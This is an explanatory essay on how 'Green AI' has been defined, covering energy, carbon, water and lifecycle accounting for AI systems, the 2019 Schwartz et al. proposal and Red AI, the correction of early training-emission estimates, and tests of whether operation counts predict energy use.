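# What "Green AI" means: definitions from computing cost to lifecycle impact

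## How AI's environmental costs are counted

Green AI is artificial intelligence built and run with its environmental impact in mind. The term dates from 2019, and the researchers who use it have never agreed on what that impact includes. Some mean the amount of arithmetic a computer performs. Others mean electricity or the greenhouse gases from generating it, and some add water, metals and the factories that make the machines. Rojahn and Grum's *Green AI* (2025) reviewed 103 studies and identified nine explicit definitions from 2020 to 2024. Water is a main concern in only one of them.

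Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is green, because they may be counting different things. Suppose a team trains a model with half the arithmetic its predecessor needed, at the same accuracy, in a data centre that runs on coal power in a dry region. The model is a clear improvement if we count arithmetic. But its training may well have emitted more carbon than that of a model that needed more arithmetic and was trained on hydroelectric power, and counting water could change the ranking again.

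In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) and expects this to reach 950 by 2030, around 3% of global demand. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports a newer IEA projection of roughly 1,000. AI accounts for only part of this, since data centres also host websites, email and storage.

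### Electricity at the chip and at the building

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer works through a body of data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs are good enough. During inference, a computer uses the finished model to answer users' questions. A developer may train a model once and then use it to produce billions of answers, so an account of training and an account of inference can describe the same model but have no figures in common.

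Both kinds of work run mostly on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at once. The energy a chip uses is its power draw multiplied by time, so one that draws 500 watts for two hours uses a kilowatt-hour (kWh). The ordinary processor and memory in the same server also use energy, as do idle servers kept ready for jumps in demand and the building's cooling. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports, from Google's internal telemetry, that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. Active accelerators used 0.14 Wh of that, the processors and memory beside them 0.06, and idle machines and building overhead 0.02 each.

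Elsworth and colleagues also recalculated the figure using the method they think earlier benchmarks used, and got 0.10 Wh. The result is lower partly because they counted only the accelerators, which accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and partly because they sampled only the most efficient tenth of data centres, which accounts for another 1.4. The prompts come from the same product in both cases.

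Engineers measure the building's share with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy that enters the facility divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every kWh of computing comes with another 0.2 kWh for cooling, fans, pumps and losses in power distribution, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 study on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's site. The industry survey in Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) found an average of 1.52, or 1.36 if larger facilities get proportionally more weight. Google reports 1.09 across its fleet.

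Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment, so it is a poor guide to total consumption. A facility whose servers use 1,000 kWh and whose cooling uses 200 kWh has a PUE of 1.2. If better software cuts the servers' use to 800 kWh and cooling stays the same, the facility saves 200 kWh but its PUE worsens to 1.25. Idle servers also count as computing equipment, so a facility can have an excellent PUE even if its servers do no useful work.

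### From electricity to carbon

Carbon intensity is the mass of greenhouse gas emitted per kWh of electricity. It is usually measured in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Carbon intensity depends on how the power is generated, so it varies by place and through the day. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026), which counts only carbon dioxide, puts the 2025 world average at 435 g per kWh, with the European Union at 170, China at 530 and India at 695. Google Maps Mania's blog post *Mapping the Carbon Footprint of the Global Grid* (2026) gives a wider range for August 2025, from 25 g in France to 688 g in Missouri.

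A hypothetical training run shows how this affects a verdict. The run uses 1,000 kWh at the servers, in a facility with a PUE of 1.2, so the facility draws 1,200 kWh from the grid. The team could run it at site P, where the carbon intensity is 400 g CO2e per kWh (a little under the IEA's world average), or at site Q, where it is 50 g. For simplicity, both intensities are averages over the hours of the run.

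| Invented training run | Site P | Site Q |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at the servers | 1,000 kWh | 1,000 kWh |
| Electricity at the facility, PUE 1.2 | 1,200 kWh | 1,200 kWh |
| Carbon intensity | 400 g CO2e per kWh | 50 g CO2e per kWh |
| Carbon from the electricity | 480 kg CO2e | 60 kg CO2e |

The run uses the same energy and the same number of floating-point operations (FPO, the basic arithmetic steps) at both sites, but its carbon emissions differ by a factor of eight. The choice of site also matters more here than the efficiency of the building. At site P, the run would emit 608 kg in a facility with Uptime Institute's average PUE of 1.52 and 436 kg in one as efficient as Google's, a saving of 28%, while moving from P to Q saves almost 88%. The world's data centres used enough electricity in 2025 for about 400 million runs of this size.

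Even for a single data center, there are two accepted ways to choose the carbon intensity of its electricity. Location-based accounting uses the mix of power on the local grid. Market-based accounting credits a company for the clean electricity it has contracted to buy. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's 2024 average was 345 g CO2e per kWh by location and 94 g by market, and they use the market-based figure throughout. The 0.24 Wh of electricity for a median Gemini prompt accounts for about 0.023 g CO2e with the market-based figure and about 0.083 g with the location-based one.

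The market-based figure rewards companies for paying for clean generation, but their contracts do not change which power plants supply the servers at a given moment. Someone who wants to know what Google has done about its emissions can reasonably use a different figure from someone who wants to know what load a prompt put on the grid, but comparing two companies requires the same kind of figure for both.

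### Hardware and water

All of the carbon counted so far belongs to the operational footprint, the impacts of running the hardware. The embodied footprint covers making, transporting and disposing of the hardware. Mining the metals and fabricating the chips produces emissions before the first training run starts, and those emissions stay the same however much the chips are used. Assigning some of them to one run or prompt means dividing them over everything the hardware does in its lifetime, and the rule for dividing them is debatable.

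Elsworth and colleagues include hardware by adding about 0.010 g CO2e per prompt, which covers embodied emissions and the company's small direct emissions. This is about 30% of the total when electricity emissions are market-based, but would be about 11% if they were location-based. Embodied carbon makes up a larger share when the power is cleaner, even if the hardware is the same, so a claim that its share of AI's footprint is large or small means little without the electricity figure.

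Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water on site. The standard measure is water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water per kWh of computing electricity. Google's WUE was 1.15 litres per kWh in both 2023 and 2024, which comes to 0.26 millilitres, or about five drops, for the median Gemini prompt. These figures are for consumption, the water that evaporates or otherwise does not come back. Withdrawal is larger because it also includes water the facility later returns, and Google consumes about 80% of what it withdraws. Companies report on either basis, and some do not say which. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* found that seven of the twenty largest data-centre operators publish no WUE. Amazon Web Services paid for the study and had the lowest WUE in it, but the ranking does not affect the count of companies that publish no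 figure.

Power stations also use water, many of them for cooling, and neither WUE nor Google's five-drop figure includes it. The omission matters because saving water on site can increase water use elsewhere. Evaporative cooling tends to lower a building's PUE, so an operator that gives it up will often need more electricity, and generating that electricity may evaporate water at a power station. A full account would need to include both kinds of water use and adjust for local water scarcity. It would still leave open how to weigh litres of water against kilograms of carbon.

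### Where the account starts and stops

Life cycle assessment (LCA) is the standard method for adding up a product's impacts from raw materials to disposal. For an AI system, the stages run from mining and chip fabrication through development, training and inference to server disposal. Before calculating the total, the assessor must set the system boundary, which defines what the assessment includes. The assessor must also choose a functional unit, the unit of service to which the impacts are assigned, such as one training run, one answer, or one task at a stated accuracy.

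Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a Gemini answer includes the energy used by idle machines and cooling. It excludes training, data storage, the external network and the user's own phone or laptop, the last two because Google does not control them. The figure therefore doesn't cover all the energy behind an answer, and Elsworth and colleagues list the exclusions plainly. Other figures come with less explanation. They point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT prompt in June 2025 without saying what it covered. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that number would still be higher than Google's if both figures covered the same things.

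The method of measurement can matter as much as the boundary. Elsworth and colleagues compare two published benchmark results for Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone can download. One result is equivalent to about 1.7 Wh per prompt (580 prompts per kWh), and the other to about 0.28 Wh (3,600 prompts per kWh). Benchmarks differ, among other things, in how many requests the chip processes at once, and processing many together uses less energy per request.

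"One prompt" is not a stable unit either. The IEA notes that generating video, working through long chains of reasoning or carrying out a task as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. This is why Elsworth and colleagues report a median, which a few very energy-intensive prompts barely affect. That seems right for describing ordinary use, but multiplying their 0.24 Wh figure by the number of prompts would not give Gemini's total consumption, which includes all the energy used by those prompts.

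Company reports sort emissions into Scope 1 (direct emissions from a company's own vehicles and generators), Scope 2 (emissions from the electricity, heat and cooling it buys) and Scope 3 (all other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products, including the manufacture of the chips it buys). An emission's scope depends on which company is reporting it, so the electricity used for one training run can be Scope 2 for the cloud provider that runs the servers and Scope 3 for the customer who rents them.

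### The questions on which definitions differ

Defining Green AI requires deciding what to measure and which phases to include. Operation counts are the easiest to obtain. In the hypothetical run, operation counts and energy use are the same at both sites, but carbon emissions differ. A definition can cover only training, as much of the early work did, or include inference as well. It can also include chip manufacturing and hardware disposal.

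A definition of Green AI also has to include performance, because environmental impact is lowest when no model is trained. Yet only three of the nine definitions that Rojahn and Grum collected mention results or model quality. A definition can require the system to reach a minimum quality, but it matters a great deal whether that minimum is the best score anyone has achieved or only what the task requires.

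The remaining disagreement is over whether Green AI should cover anything besides costs. Some authors include AI that reduces environmental harm elsewhere, for instance by cutting a factory's energy use. Rojahn and Grum count such benefits only if they are quantified within the same declared boundary as the costs. Their definition also requires published targets, measured or calibrated evidence, and a statement of the uncertainty. *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the carbon footprints of deep-learning models, includes inclusivity, equity and responsible governance in Green AI as well. Rojahn and Grum would leave fairness and labour rights to a separate, wider programme, Sustainable AI, and limit Green AI to the measurable ecological performance of the systems themselves.

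## 2019–2020: Green AI as research that counts its computing cost

The earliest definition of Green AI covered research, not products, and counted only the amount of arithmetic performed. In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked their field to judge a paper by the efficiency of its method as well as the accuracy of its results. The four authors, all then at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, posted the paper in July 2019 and published a revised journal version with a changed definition in 2020. They were responding to two recent findings, on how fast the computation behind AI was growing and on the carbon it emitted.

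### A 300,000-fold increase

The growth figure comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of the computation used to train well-known systems. When possible, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications a model needed for one training example and multiplied them by the number of examples processed. When a paper gave too little detail, OpenAI estimated the total from the number of chips and the days of training, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their rated speed. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

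Training computation rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law (the long-running tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double in about that time). At the older pace, it would have risen sixfold over the same period. Better chips explain part of the difference, but the OpenAI researchers attribute most of it to people finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

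They regarded computation as an easily measured input to progress rather than a problem of cost, and more of it seemed to improve performance quite predictably. They also listed important results that had needed little computation. Training the first Transformer, the 2017 design on which most language models are based, took only about 15 times as much computation as training AlexNet. Schwartz and colleagues reproduced the same graph as evidence that AI research was becoming too damaging to the environment and too expensive for most of the people who might want to do it.

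The growth has since slowed a little. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The total increase is about 10,000-fold.

### The carbon estimates and their correction

A month before the Green AI paper, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, had estimated the carbon emitted in training several language models. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.) They ran each model for up to a day, sampled the power draw of the chips, and scaled up using the training times that the original developers had published. They then multiplied by an average PUE of 1.58 and by the average carbon intensity of US electricity, about 433 g per kWh. Their main results, converted from pounds, were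 these:

| What the estimate covers | CO2e |
|---|---|
| Training a text-analysis model once | 18 kg |
| All the tuning and experiments behind that model | 35.6 tonnes |
| Training the larger original Transformer once | 87 kg |
| Training BERT, a Google language model, once | 652 kg |
| An automated search for a better Transformer design | 284 tonnes |
| For comparison: an average car over its lifetime, with fuel | 57 tonnes |

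The second row comes from the authors' logs. Over 172 days, they ran 4,789 training jobs to develop the text-analysis model, using 27 years of chip time. The whole project emitted about 2,000 times as much as training the model once.

The search in the fifth row became famous. Google researchers had found a model design called the Evolved Transformer through neural architecture search, in which software tries out many designs and keeps the best. Strubell and colleagues pointed out that the search improved the best English-to-German translation score by just 0.1 points on BLEU, the usual scale, and cost at least $150,000 in rented computing. They had no access to Google's records, so they estimated the emissions as if the search had run on ordinary graphics chips in an average US data centre. They came to about the lifetime emissions of five cars.

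The 2019 estimate of the search's emissions was 88 times too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at Google, used the company's own data in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* and put the figure at 3.2 tonnes. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) traces the error to two causes. The 2019 estimate assumed a full-size task throughout, but Google's researchers had tested candidate designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best, so the estimated computation was 18.7 times too high. Google's chips and data centre also emitted about a fifth as much carbon for the same computation as the average ones assumed in the estimate.

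Readers also mistook the emissions of the one-time search for those of training a model. VentureBeat, in its July 2019 report on the Green AI proposal, wrote that a single model emits 284 tons during training. The 2022 Google paper gives a figure of 2.4 kg for training the Evolved Transformer after the search had found it, about 120,000 times less. A search of this kind can also prevent more emissions than it causes. The 2021 paper calculates that using the new design to train one large chatbot, Meena, avoided 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

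The correction didn't change the other rows of the table. If anything, the ordinary training figures were low. For the larger Transformer, on the same type of chip in an average US data centre, Patterson and colleagues estimated 136 kg, against the original 87. Emissions from actual training runs soon exceeded even the inflated number. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, emitted an estimated 552 tonnes. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, cites company reports of 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma models and 11,390 for Meta's Llama 3 family. The five-cars figure, which was far too high for the search it described, is therefore far too low for a large language model now. Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use in April 2025 and found that 9% still repeated it.

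Both versions of the Green AI paper came out before the correction and relied on the 2019 estimates for their claim that AI's carbon footprint was surprisingly large. This weakens the claim as made in 2019, but I don't think it weakens the proposal much. The error occurred because the Google researchers had not published the energy use of their search and had described the small stand-in task so briefly that outsiders missed it. Patterson and colleagues concluded that researchers should publish such figures themselves, and agreed that efficiency should count when a field judges computationally expensive work.

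### Red AI and the cost of a result

Schwartz and colleagues named the practice they were objecting to Red AI. It is research that seeks record accuracy through massive computation, in effect "buying" a stronger result. To show where the money goes, they wrote the cost of a result as a product of three factors:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

R is the result that a paper reports. E is the cost of processing one example, such as one image or one sentence. D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the number of layers in a model. Researchers usually choose them by training many versions and seeing which does best. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so doubling E, D or H doubles the cost.

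The invented training run's 1,000 kWh at the servers could come from a single experiment that processes 10 million examples at 0.1 Wh each. A smaller model that halves E would bring the total to 500 kWh. Doubling the dataset with the original model would bring it to 2,000 kWh. If the team instead tries 30 settings with the original model and dataset, the total is 30,000 kWh, and a paper that reports only the final run's energy accounts for a thirtieth of it. Because the factors multiply, halving E across 30 experiments saves 15,000 kWh instead of 500.

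The authors had examples of each kind of growth:

- **E:** OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, against about 350 million for the large version of BERT from the year before. The strongest AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, needed 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips to play a single game.
- **D:** BERT learned from 3 billion word fragments, and its successor XLNet from 32 billion.
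- **H:** A Google team had trained 12,800 networks in one architecture search.

In that last case, according to the OpenAI analysis, training each candidate network took about a third of the computation that AlexNet had needed, a modest amount by the standards of the time. The search trained 12,800 candidates, so it took about 4,000 times as much computation as AlexNet.

Schwartz and colleagues admitted that the equation was a simplification. Some settings make a model slower than others, so E varies across experiments, and the equation has no term for the number of epochs, or passes through the whole dataset during training. It also leaves out the computation a model uses to produce answers after publication. That is reasonable for a research paper, which needs no further computation once it has its result, but it means the equation cannot describe the computation used by a product with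 millions of users.

H was the factor researchers reported least, and the evidence on it has since become much stronger. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) measured the development work behind a series of language models and put its impact at about half that of training them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) did the same for Olmo 3, a newer family of open models. (Smith also co-wrote the Green AI paper.) It describes the earlier result slightly differently, as about half of *total* computing. Either way, development's share was much higher for Olmo 3, at 82.2% of chip-hours, so a report on the final runs alone would have understated the impact roughly fivefold.

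Their explanation is that a modern model goes through at least six stages of training, up from one main stage, and each needs its own experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, reached a similar result from company finances. Final training runs took 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the last two being smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the spending covers more than H, since it includes basic research and models that the companies never released.

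The 2019 equation treats D as a quantity of data that already exists. But the Olmo 3 team used other models to write part of its training data, and Morrison and colleagues estimate that this emitted 675 tonnes, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs. An equation for current models would need a term for the computing used to make the data.

### The evidence that researchers ignored cost

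To find out how common Red AI was, Schwartz and colleagues checked 60 papers from three leading conferences for what each claimed as its main contribution. Accuracy was the target in 90% of the papers from ACL (on language), 80% from NeurIPS (on machine learning generally) and 75% from CVPR (on computer vision). Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers claimed a new efficiency result. The share at NeurIPS was higher, at 55%, largely because many of its papers are theoretical and prove how fast a method converges on an answer.

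Sixty papers is a small sample. If it was divided evenly, each conference supplied 20 papers, and the gap between 90% and 75% is three papers. A larger problem is that the survey recorded what the papers aimed at, not how much computing they used. It counts a paper that improves accuracy on a single laptop the same as one that uses a thousand rented chips. The survey is good evidence that researchers got little credit for efficiency, but weaker evidence that Red AI was prevalent, which it was meant to show.

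Schwartz and colleagues argue against Red AI mainly on the grounds of diminishing returns. Performance tends to rise with the logarithm of model size, of data, and probably of the number of experiments, while computation rises in direct proportion to each. Each equal step in accuracy therefore multiplies the computation needed. If ten times as much data adds two percentage points of accuracy, and the first system takes 1,000 kWh to train, the next two points take 10,000 kWh and the two after that 100,000 kWh. Among image classifiers, they found that ResNeXt needed almost 35% more operations per image than its predecessor ResNet for a 0.5% gain in accuracy. ResNets that differed only in the number of layers showed the same pattern.

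Diminishing returns don't prove that the extra computation was wasted. Half a percent on a benchmark might be trivial or might make a system usable, and the curve doesn't show which. *Green AI* acknowledged that large investments still produced gains, though at a falling rate, and that finding the saturation point was an open question, as it still is. Epoch AI describes the years since as a period in which more computation, power and data have consistently produced better performance. That is compatible with diminishing returns, as long as someone keeps paying for the next multiple of computation.

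### Why they chose to count operations

To reward efficiency, a field needs a way to measure it. Schwartz and colleagues wanted a measure that would give the same result across laboratories, times and machines, so that any difference between two results would come from the models. They considered five measures and rejected four.

The goal of "Green AI" was to reduce carbon emissions, but these depend on the local grid. Moving the hypothetical run from site P to site Q would let a team report an eightfold improvement without changing its model. The paper also objected to letting companies cancel emissions by buying carbon credits, saying it was unclear whether this worked as well as using less energy.

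Measuring electricity use removes the effect of the grid but not of the hardware. Patterson and colleagues later estimated that training the larger Transformer, which takes about 1.6 × 10^19 operations wherever it is done, uses 316 kWh on older graphics chips in an average US data centre and 40 kWh on Google's own chips in Iowa. Running time also depends on the hardware, and on whatever else the machine is doing.

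A model's parameter count does not depend on the hardware, but models use their parameters differently. A deep model may do far more computation than a wide one with the same number of parameters. AlexNet has more parameters than ResNet but performs far fewer operations, and is much less accurate.

The remaining measure was FPO, the number of additions and multiplications, which researchers can calculate from a model's design without a meter. For example, multiplying a 1,000-by-1,000 table of numbers by a list of 1,000 numbers takes a million multiplications and nearly as many additions, or about two million FPO. A model consists largely of steps like this, and its total is the sum over all the steps, repeated for every example and every experiment. Schwartz and colleagues argued that FPO is the same on any hardware, correlates with running time, and is tied to energy because it measures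 the work a machine does.

The 2019 version of "Green AI" lists two limits of counting floating-point operations (FPO). The count leaves out memory, which can use energy and cost money of its own. It also depends on how well the program is written, since two implementations of one model may do very different amounts of work, though the paper argues that good implementations deserve credit for this. The 2020 version adds a third limit and lists it first. Moving data between the parts of a computer takes energy too, so FPO doesn't always match energy use or running time. Accordingly, the 2020 version describes FPO and running time as "often correlated" rather than "strongly correlated". Patterson and colleagues at Google soon went further, calling FPO a poor measure because time and energy can be unrelated to it.

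Every choice of metric involves a trade-off. Moving the Transformer from the old graphics chips to Google's chips cuts its electricity use to about an eighth, but FPO gives no credit for this. "Green AI" accepts this limitation deliberately. It encourages efficient hardware but attributes the growth in computing cost mainly to choices about models and algorithms, so it focuses on those. This makes FPO sensible for comparing the ideas in research papers, but much less convincing as a measure of environmental harm.

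"Green AI" also called for papers to show how accuracy changes with budget, since the best model at a small budget is often not the best at a large one. It asked for results at several training set sizes, so that a team with little money could compare its work at the small end. It asked conference reviewers to accept efficiency as a contribution, and praised organisations that released trained models so that others did not have to train them again. By 2021, two language conferences, EACL and NAACL, had opened "Efficient and Green" tracks, as Patterson and colleagues noted.

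### Two wordings of the definition

The preprint defines Green AI as research that "yields novel results without increasing computational cost, and ideally reducing it". The journal version defines it as research that yields novel results while "taking into account the computational cost" and encourages a reduction in the resources spent. Research that increases computational cost can therefore qualify under the journal definition but not under the preprint's.

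Suppose the hypothetical 1,000 kWh run produced the previous best system for some task, and four teams now publish new results using the same hardware.

| New paper | 2019 wording | 2020 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy, half the computation, cost reported | Green | Green |
| Higher accuracy, 10% more computation, cost reported and weighed against the gain | Not green | Green |
| Higher accuracy, same computation, cost never considered | Green | Not green |
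| Higher accuracy, ten times the computation, cost never considered | Not green | Not green |

The second wording is looser than the first for the second paper in the table, but stricter for the third. The third paper did not increase computation, but only by luck or habit, so it meets the first wording, which tests the amount of computation, and fails the second, which tests whether researchers considered it. The definition of Red AI changed in the same direction. The 2020 version adds that Red AI disregards the cost, so an enormous training run whose cost is carefully accounted for is Red by the preprint's definition but arguably not by the journal's.

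The 2019 wording, "without increasing," needs a baseline but doesn't supply one. If the best earlier system used a million kWh, a new one that also used a million would qualify. The 2020 wording, "taking into account," needs no baseline, but any team willing to report its computing cost seems able to meet it. A team that used ten times the computation and reported all of it would satisfy the first half of the 2020 sentence, but readers would have to judge whether it had encouraged a reduction. I think the 2019 wording is easier to apply, but the 2020 wording is closer to the paper's aim of having reviewers see the computing cost and judge whether the result was worth it.

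Neither the preprint's wording nor the journal version's sets a minimum performance. The preprint's conclusion supports savings that come "with a minimal reduction in performance", and the journal version keeps that phrase and adds better use of a fixed budget as another route. Other researchers later turned Green AI into a stricter test that requires the same performance at lower cost.

The words carbon, water and energy do not appear in either sentence, and both exclude deployed products because these yield no novel results. Cutting computation was expected to benefit the environment, but the definition includes no test of whether it does.

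### Poorer researchers, Red AI's place, and climate work

Green AI aimed to widen access to research as well as reduce its environmental impact. Schwartz and colleagues described it as research that is "more environmentally friendly and inclusive", and they repeatedly used the example of an inspired undergraduate with a laptop whose paper could get into a leading conference. Oren Etzioni, the fourth author and then head of the institute, told GeekWire that students, academics, startups and people from emerging economies could be shut out if leading research needed "say, a billion dollars".

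Strubell and colleagues had made the same complaint a month earlier but proposed a different remedy, that governments fund shared computing centres for academics. They calculated that buying the hardware for their own 172-day project would have cost $145,000, about half the estimated price of renting it on demand.

These remedies can serve one of the two aims, lower emissions and wider participation, without the other. A public computing centre would let more people do expensive research but might well raise total emissions. A company that trains a giant model entirely on wind power has a small operational footprint, but this doesn't help an undergraduate with a laptop do such research. Patterson and colleagues likewise argued that cheaper training would matter even if data centres emitted no carbon, because it lets more people take part. Cutting computation serves both aims, which partly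 explains why "Green AI" defined the term that way. FPO is still an imperfect guide for the student, because it leaves out memory, which is often her first obstacle. In 2019, as "Green AI" noted, nobody could reproduce the best results of the large BERT model on a single graphics chip.

"Green AI" presents its approach as "a valuable option not an exclusive mandate". It calls Red AI work valuable for showing what larger models and datasets can do, but objects that such work has become too dominant. The 2020 version adds that using a lot of computation to train a model can be worthwhile if many projects reuse it. The paper sets no ceiling on computation and doesn't call for anyone to stop training large models. People who cite it in support of such limits go beyond what it proposes, though they may be right to.

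Finally, whether research counts as Green AI doesn't depend on what the AI is for. Schwartz and colleagues mentioned machine learning that reduces emissions from cement plants, tracks the results of animal conservation, or might help manage forest fires. They called these applications important but "orthogonal" to, or independent of, their subject. A model doesn't become Green AI by cutting a cement plant's fuel use, however much carbon that saves, and by the same reasoning a novel and unusually efficient method for finding oil would qualify.

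## 2020–2023: Operation counts compared with energy and carbon

The 2019 proposal recommended counting floating-point operations (FPO, often written as FLOPs) partly because a model that does less arithmetic should need less electricity. Very few researchers had the data to check this. In *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints of Machine Learning*, Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020) took a random sample of 100 papers from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. One measured energy, none reported carbon, 17 gave some measure of computation, such as FPO, and 45 gave running times.

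Measuring was getting easier by then. Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, offered an online calculator that estimates a training run's emissions from the type of chip, the hours of training and the location of the servers. Henderson and colleagues went further and wrote software that reads the hardware's own power sensors while an experiment runs. It calculates the total as follows:

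Energy = PUE × Σ (s_mem · E_mem + s_cpu · E_cpu + s_gpu · E_gpu)

The sum covers every process in the experiment. Each E is the energy used by the memory, the ordinary processor (CPU) or the graphics chip (GPU), and each s is the process's share of that component's activity. On a shared machine, a process responsible for a quarter of the processor's activity is assigned a quarter of its energy use. The software then multiplies the total by the carbon intensity of the local grid. In California, where live data were available, experiments run by day emitted about two-thirds as much carbon as those run at night, because of solar power.

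### How well operation counts predicted energy

Henderson and colleagues used the software to test how closely FPO tracks energy use and running time. They ran a single image through a range of trained image classifiers, 50,000 times each, and repeated this four times. They then fitted straight lines to the results and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation that a line explains, from 0 to 1. Across different designs, R² was 0.083 for FPO against energy and 0.005 for FPO against running time. Among versions of one design, VGG, which use the same kinds of operation in different amounts, it was 0.999 for energy and 0.998 for time.

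So a researcher can trust the count when shrinking a VGG network, but not when proposing a new kind of network. This is a weakness in a measure meant for judging new papers, many of which propose new designs. But the set-up probably made the mismatch look worse than it would be in heavy use. Processing one image at a time uses little of a GPU's capacity, and later tests found operation counts least reliable in that situation.

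Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, found a similar problem with speed. They compared models by parameters, FPO and running time, and the ranking often changed with the measure. Among image classifiers, EfficientNets were the most accurate for a given number of parameters or operations, but Swin Transformers were more accurate for a given running time. EfficientNets came out of an automated search that rewarded low FPO, which helps explain why they do best on that measure.

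Comparing a deep network with a wide one showed the same effect. A 48-layer network and a shallower, wider one had similar parameter counts and FPO, and the deep one was clearly more efficient by those measures. Its advantage was no longer clear when measured by time, because layers have to run one after another, while the calculations within a wide layer can run in parallel.

Parameter counts were the least reliable of the three measures. Some vision models split an image into patches before processing it, and larger patches require far less computation. Increasing the patch size from 8 to 64 pixels cut one model's FPO about 84-fold and its running time about 65-fold, but its parameter count rose from 86.5 million to 95.3 million.

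Dehghani and colleagues didn't measure electricity use. A slower model usually uses more energy on the same chip because the chip runs for longer, but power draw also varies, so a ranking by energy could differ from all of theirs. They advised researchers to report every available measure and to limit efficiency claims to the set-up tested. They agreed with Henderson and colleagues that one measure is often enough to compare models within a single family.

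### Why fewer operations may not save energy

Memory traffic is one reason operation counts don't track energy use. Patterson and colleagues estimated that one 16-bit arithmetic operation uses 0.21 picojoules and one access to main memory uses 1,300, about 6,000 times as much. Suppose a model does a trillion operations and goes to main memory once per thousand operations. The arithmetic uses 0.21 joules and the memory accesses use 1.3. Halving the arithmetic would save 7% of the total energy, while halving the memory accesses would save 43% without changing the operation count. As an example of the mismatch, they cite an automated search that found faster models with 2.4 times as many operations. They wanted researchers to focus on reducing memory accesses rather than operations.

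Energy use also depends on hardware utilisation. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Do the Joules Go?* that a chip uses static power whenever it is on and additional dynamic power when it is working. If a chip draws 200 watts when idle and 600 at full load, a job that keeps it fully busy for an hour uses 600 watt-hours (Wh). If the chip spends half its time waiting for data, the same job takes two hours at an average of 400 watts and uses 800 Wh, a third more energy for the same arithmetic.

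Manufacturers' peak ratings don't show how efficiently chips run real models. NVIDIA's V100 chip was rated to do 1.5 times as much arithmetic per watt as Google's TPU v3. When Patterson and colleagues compared measurements from large language models, the TPU did 2.0 times as much per watt as the V100. Most of the team worked at Google, but the direction of the result is plausible because both chips fell well short of their ratings and the V100 fell further.

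Sparse models are designed to do less arithmetic. In some, many parameters are zero, so the computer can in principle skip those multiplications. Others, called mixtures of experts, have many separate blocks and send each input through only a few of them. Dehghani and colleagues point out that both kinds can cut theoretical FPO by several orders of magnitude without a matching speed-up. Current chips are much better at multiplying full tables of numbers than scattered ones, and a mixture of experts needs extra work to route inputs and makes it harder to process many of them together.

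Operation counts can also be a poor guide to training time for some ordinary operations. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2018 study of MobileNet, an image network designed to need few operations, in which one type of filter accounted for 3% of the arithmetic but 83% of the training time.

### Model, machine, data centre and location

Patterson and colleagues argued in 2021 that the choice of model is only one of several things that determine emissions. They split the energy of a training run into its parts before multiplying it by carbon intensity:

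Energy (kWh) = hours × number of chips × average power per chip (kW) × PUE

The GPT-3 estimate uses 14.8 days on 10,000 chips, 330 watts per chip (including its share of the server) and a PUE of 1.10. That gives about 1.29 million kWh, and at 429 g CO2e per kWh it gives the 552 tonnes already mentioned. The formula doesn't include FPO, so fewer operations lower the estimate only if they shorten the run or reduce the power.

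How much energy a model saves by using fewer operations depends on the chip. The Evolved Transformer needs 36% fewer operations than the larger original Transformer and is slightly more accurate. In the same Google data centre, training it took 16% less energy on older GPUs and 25% less on Google's chips.

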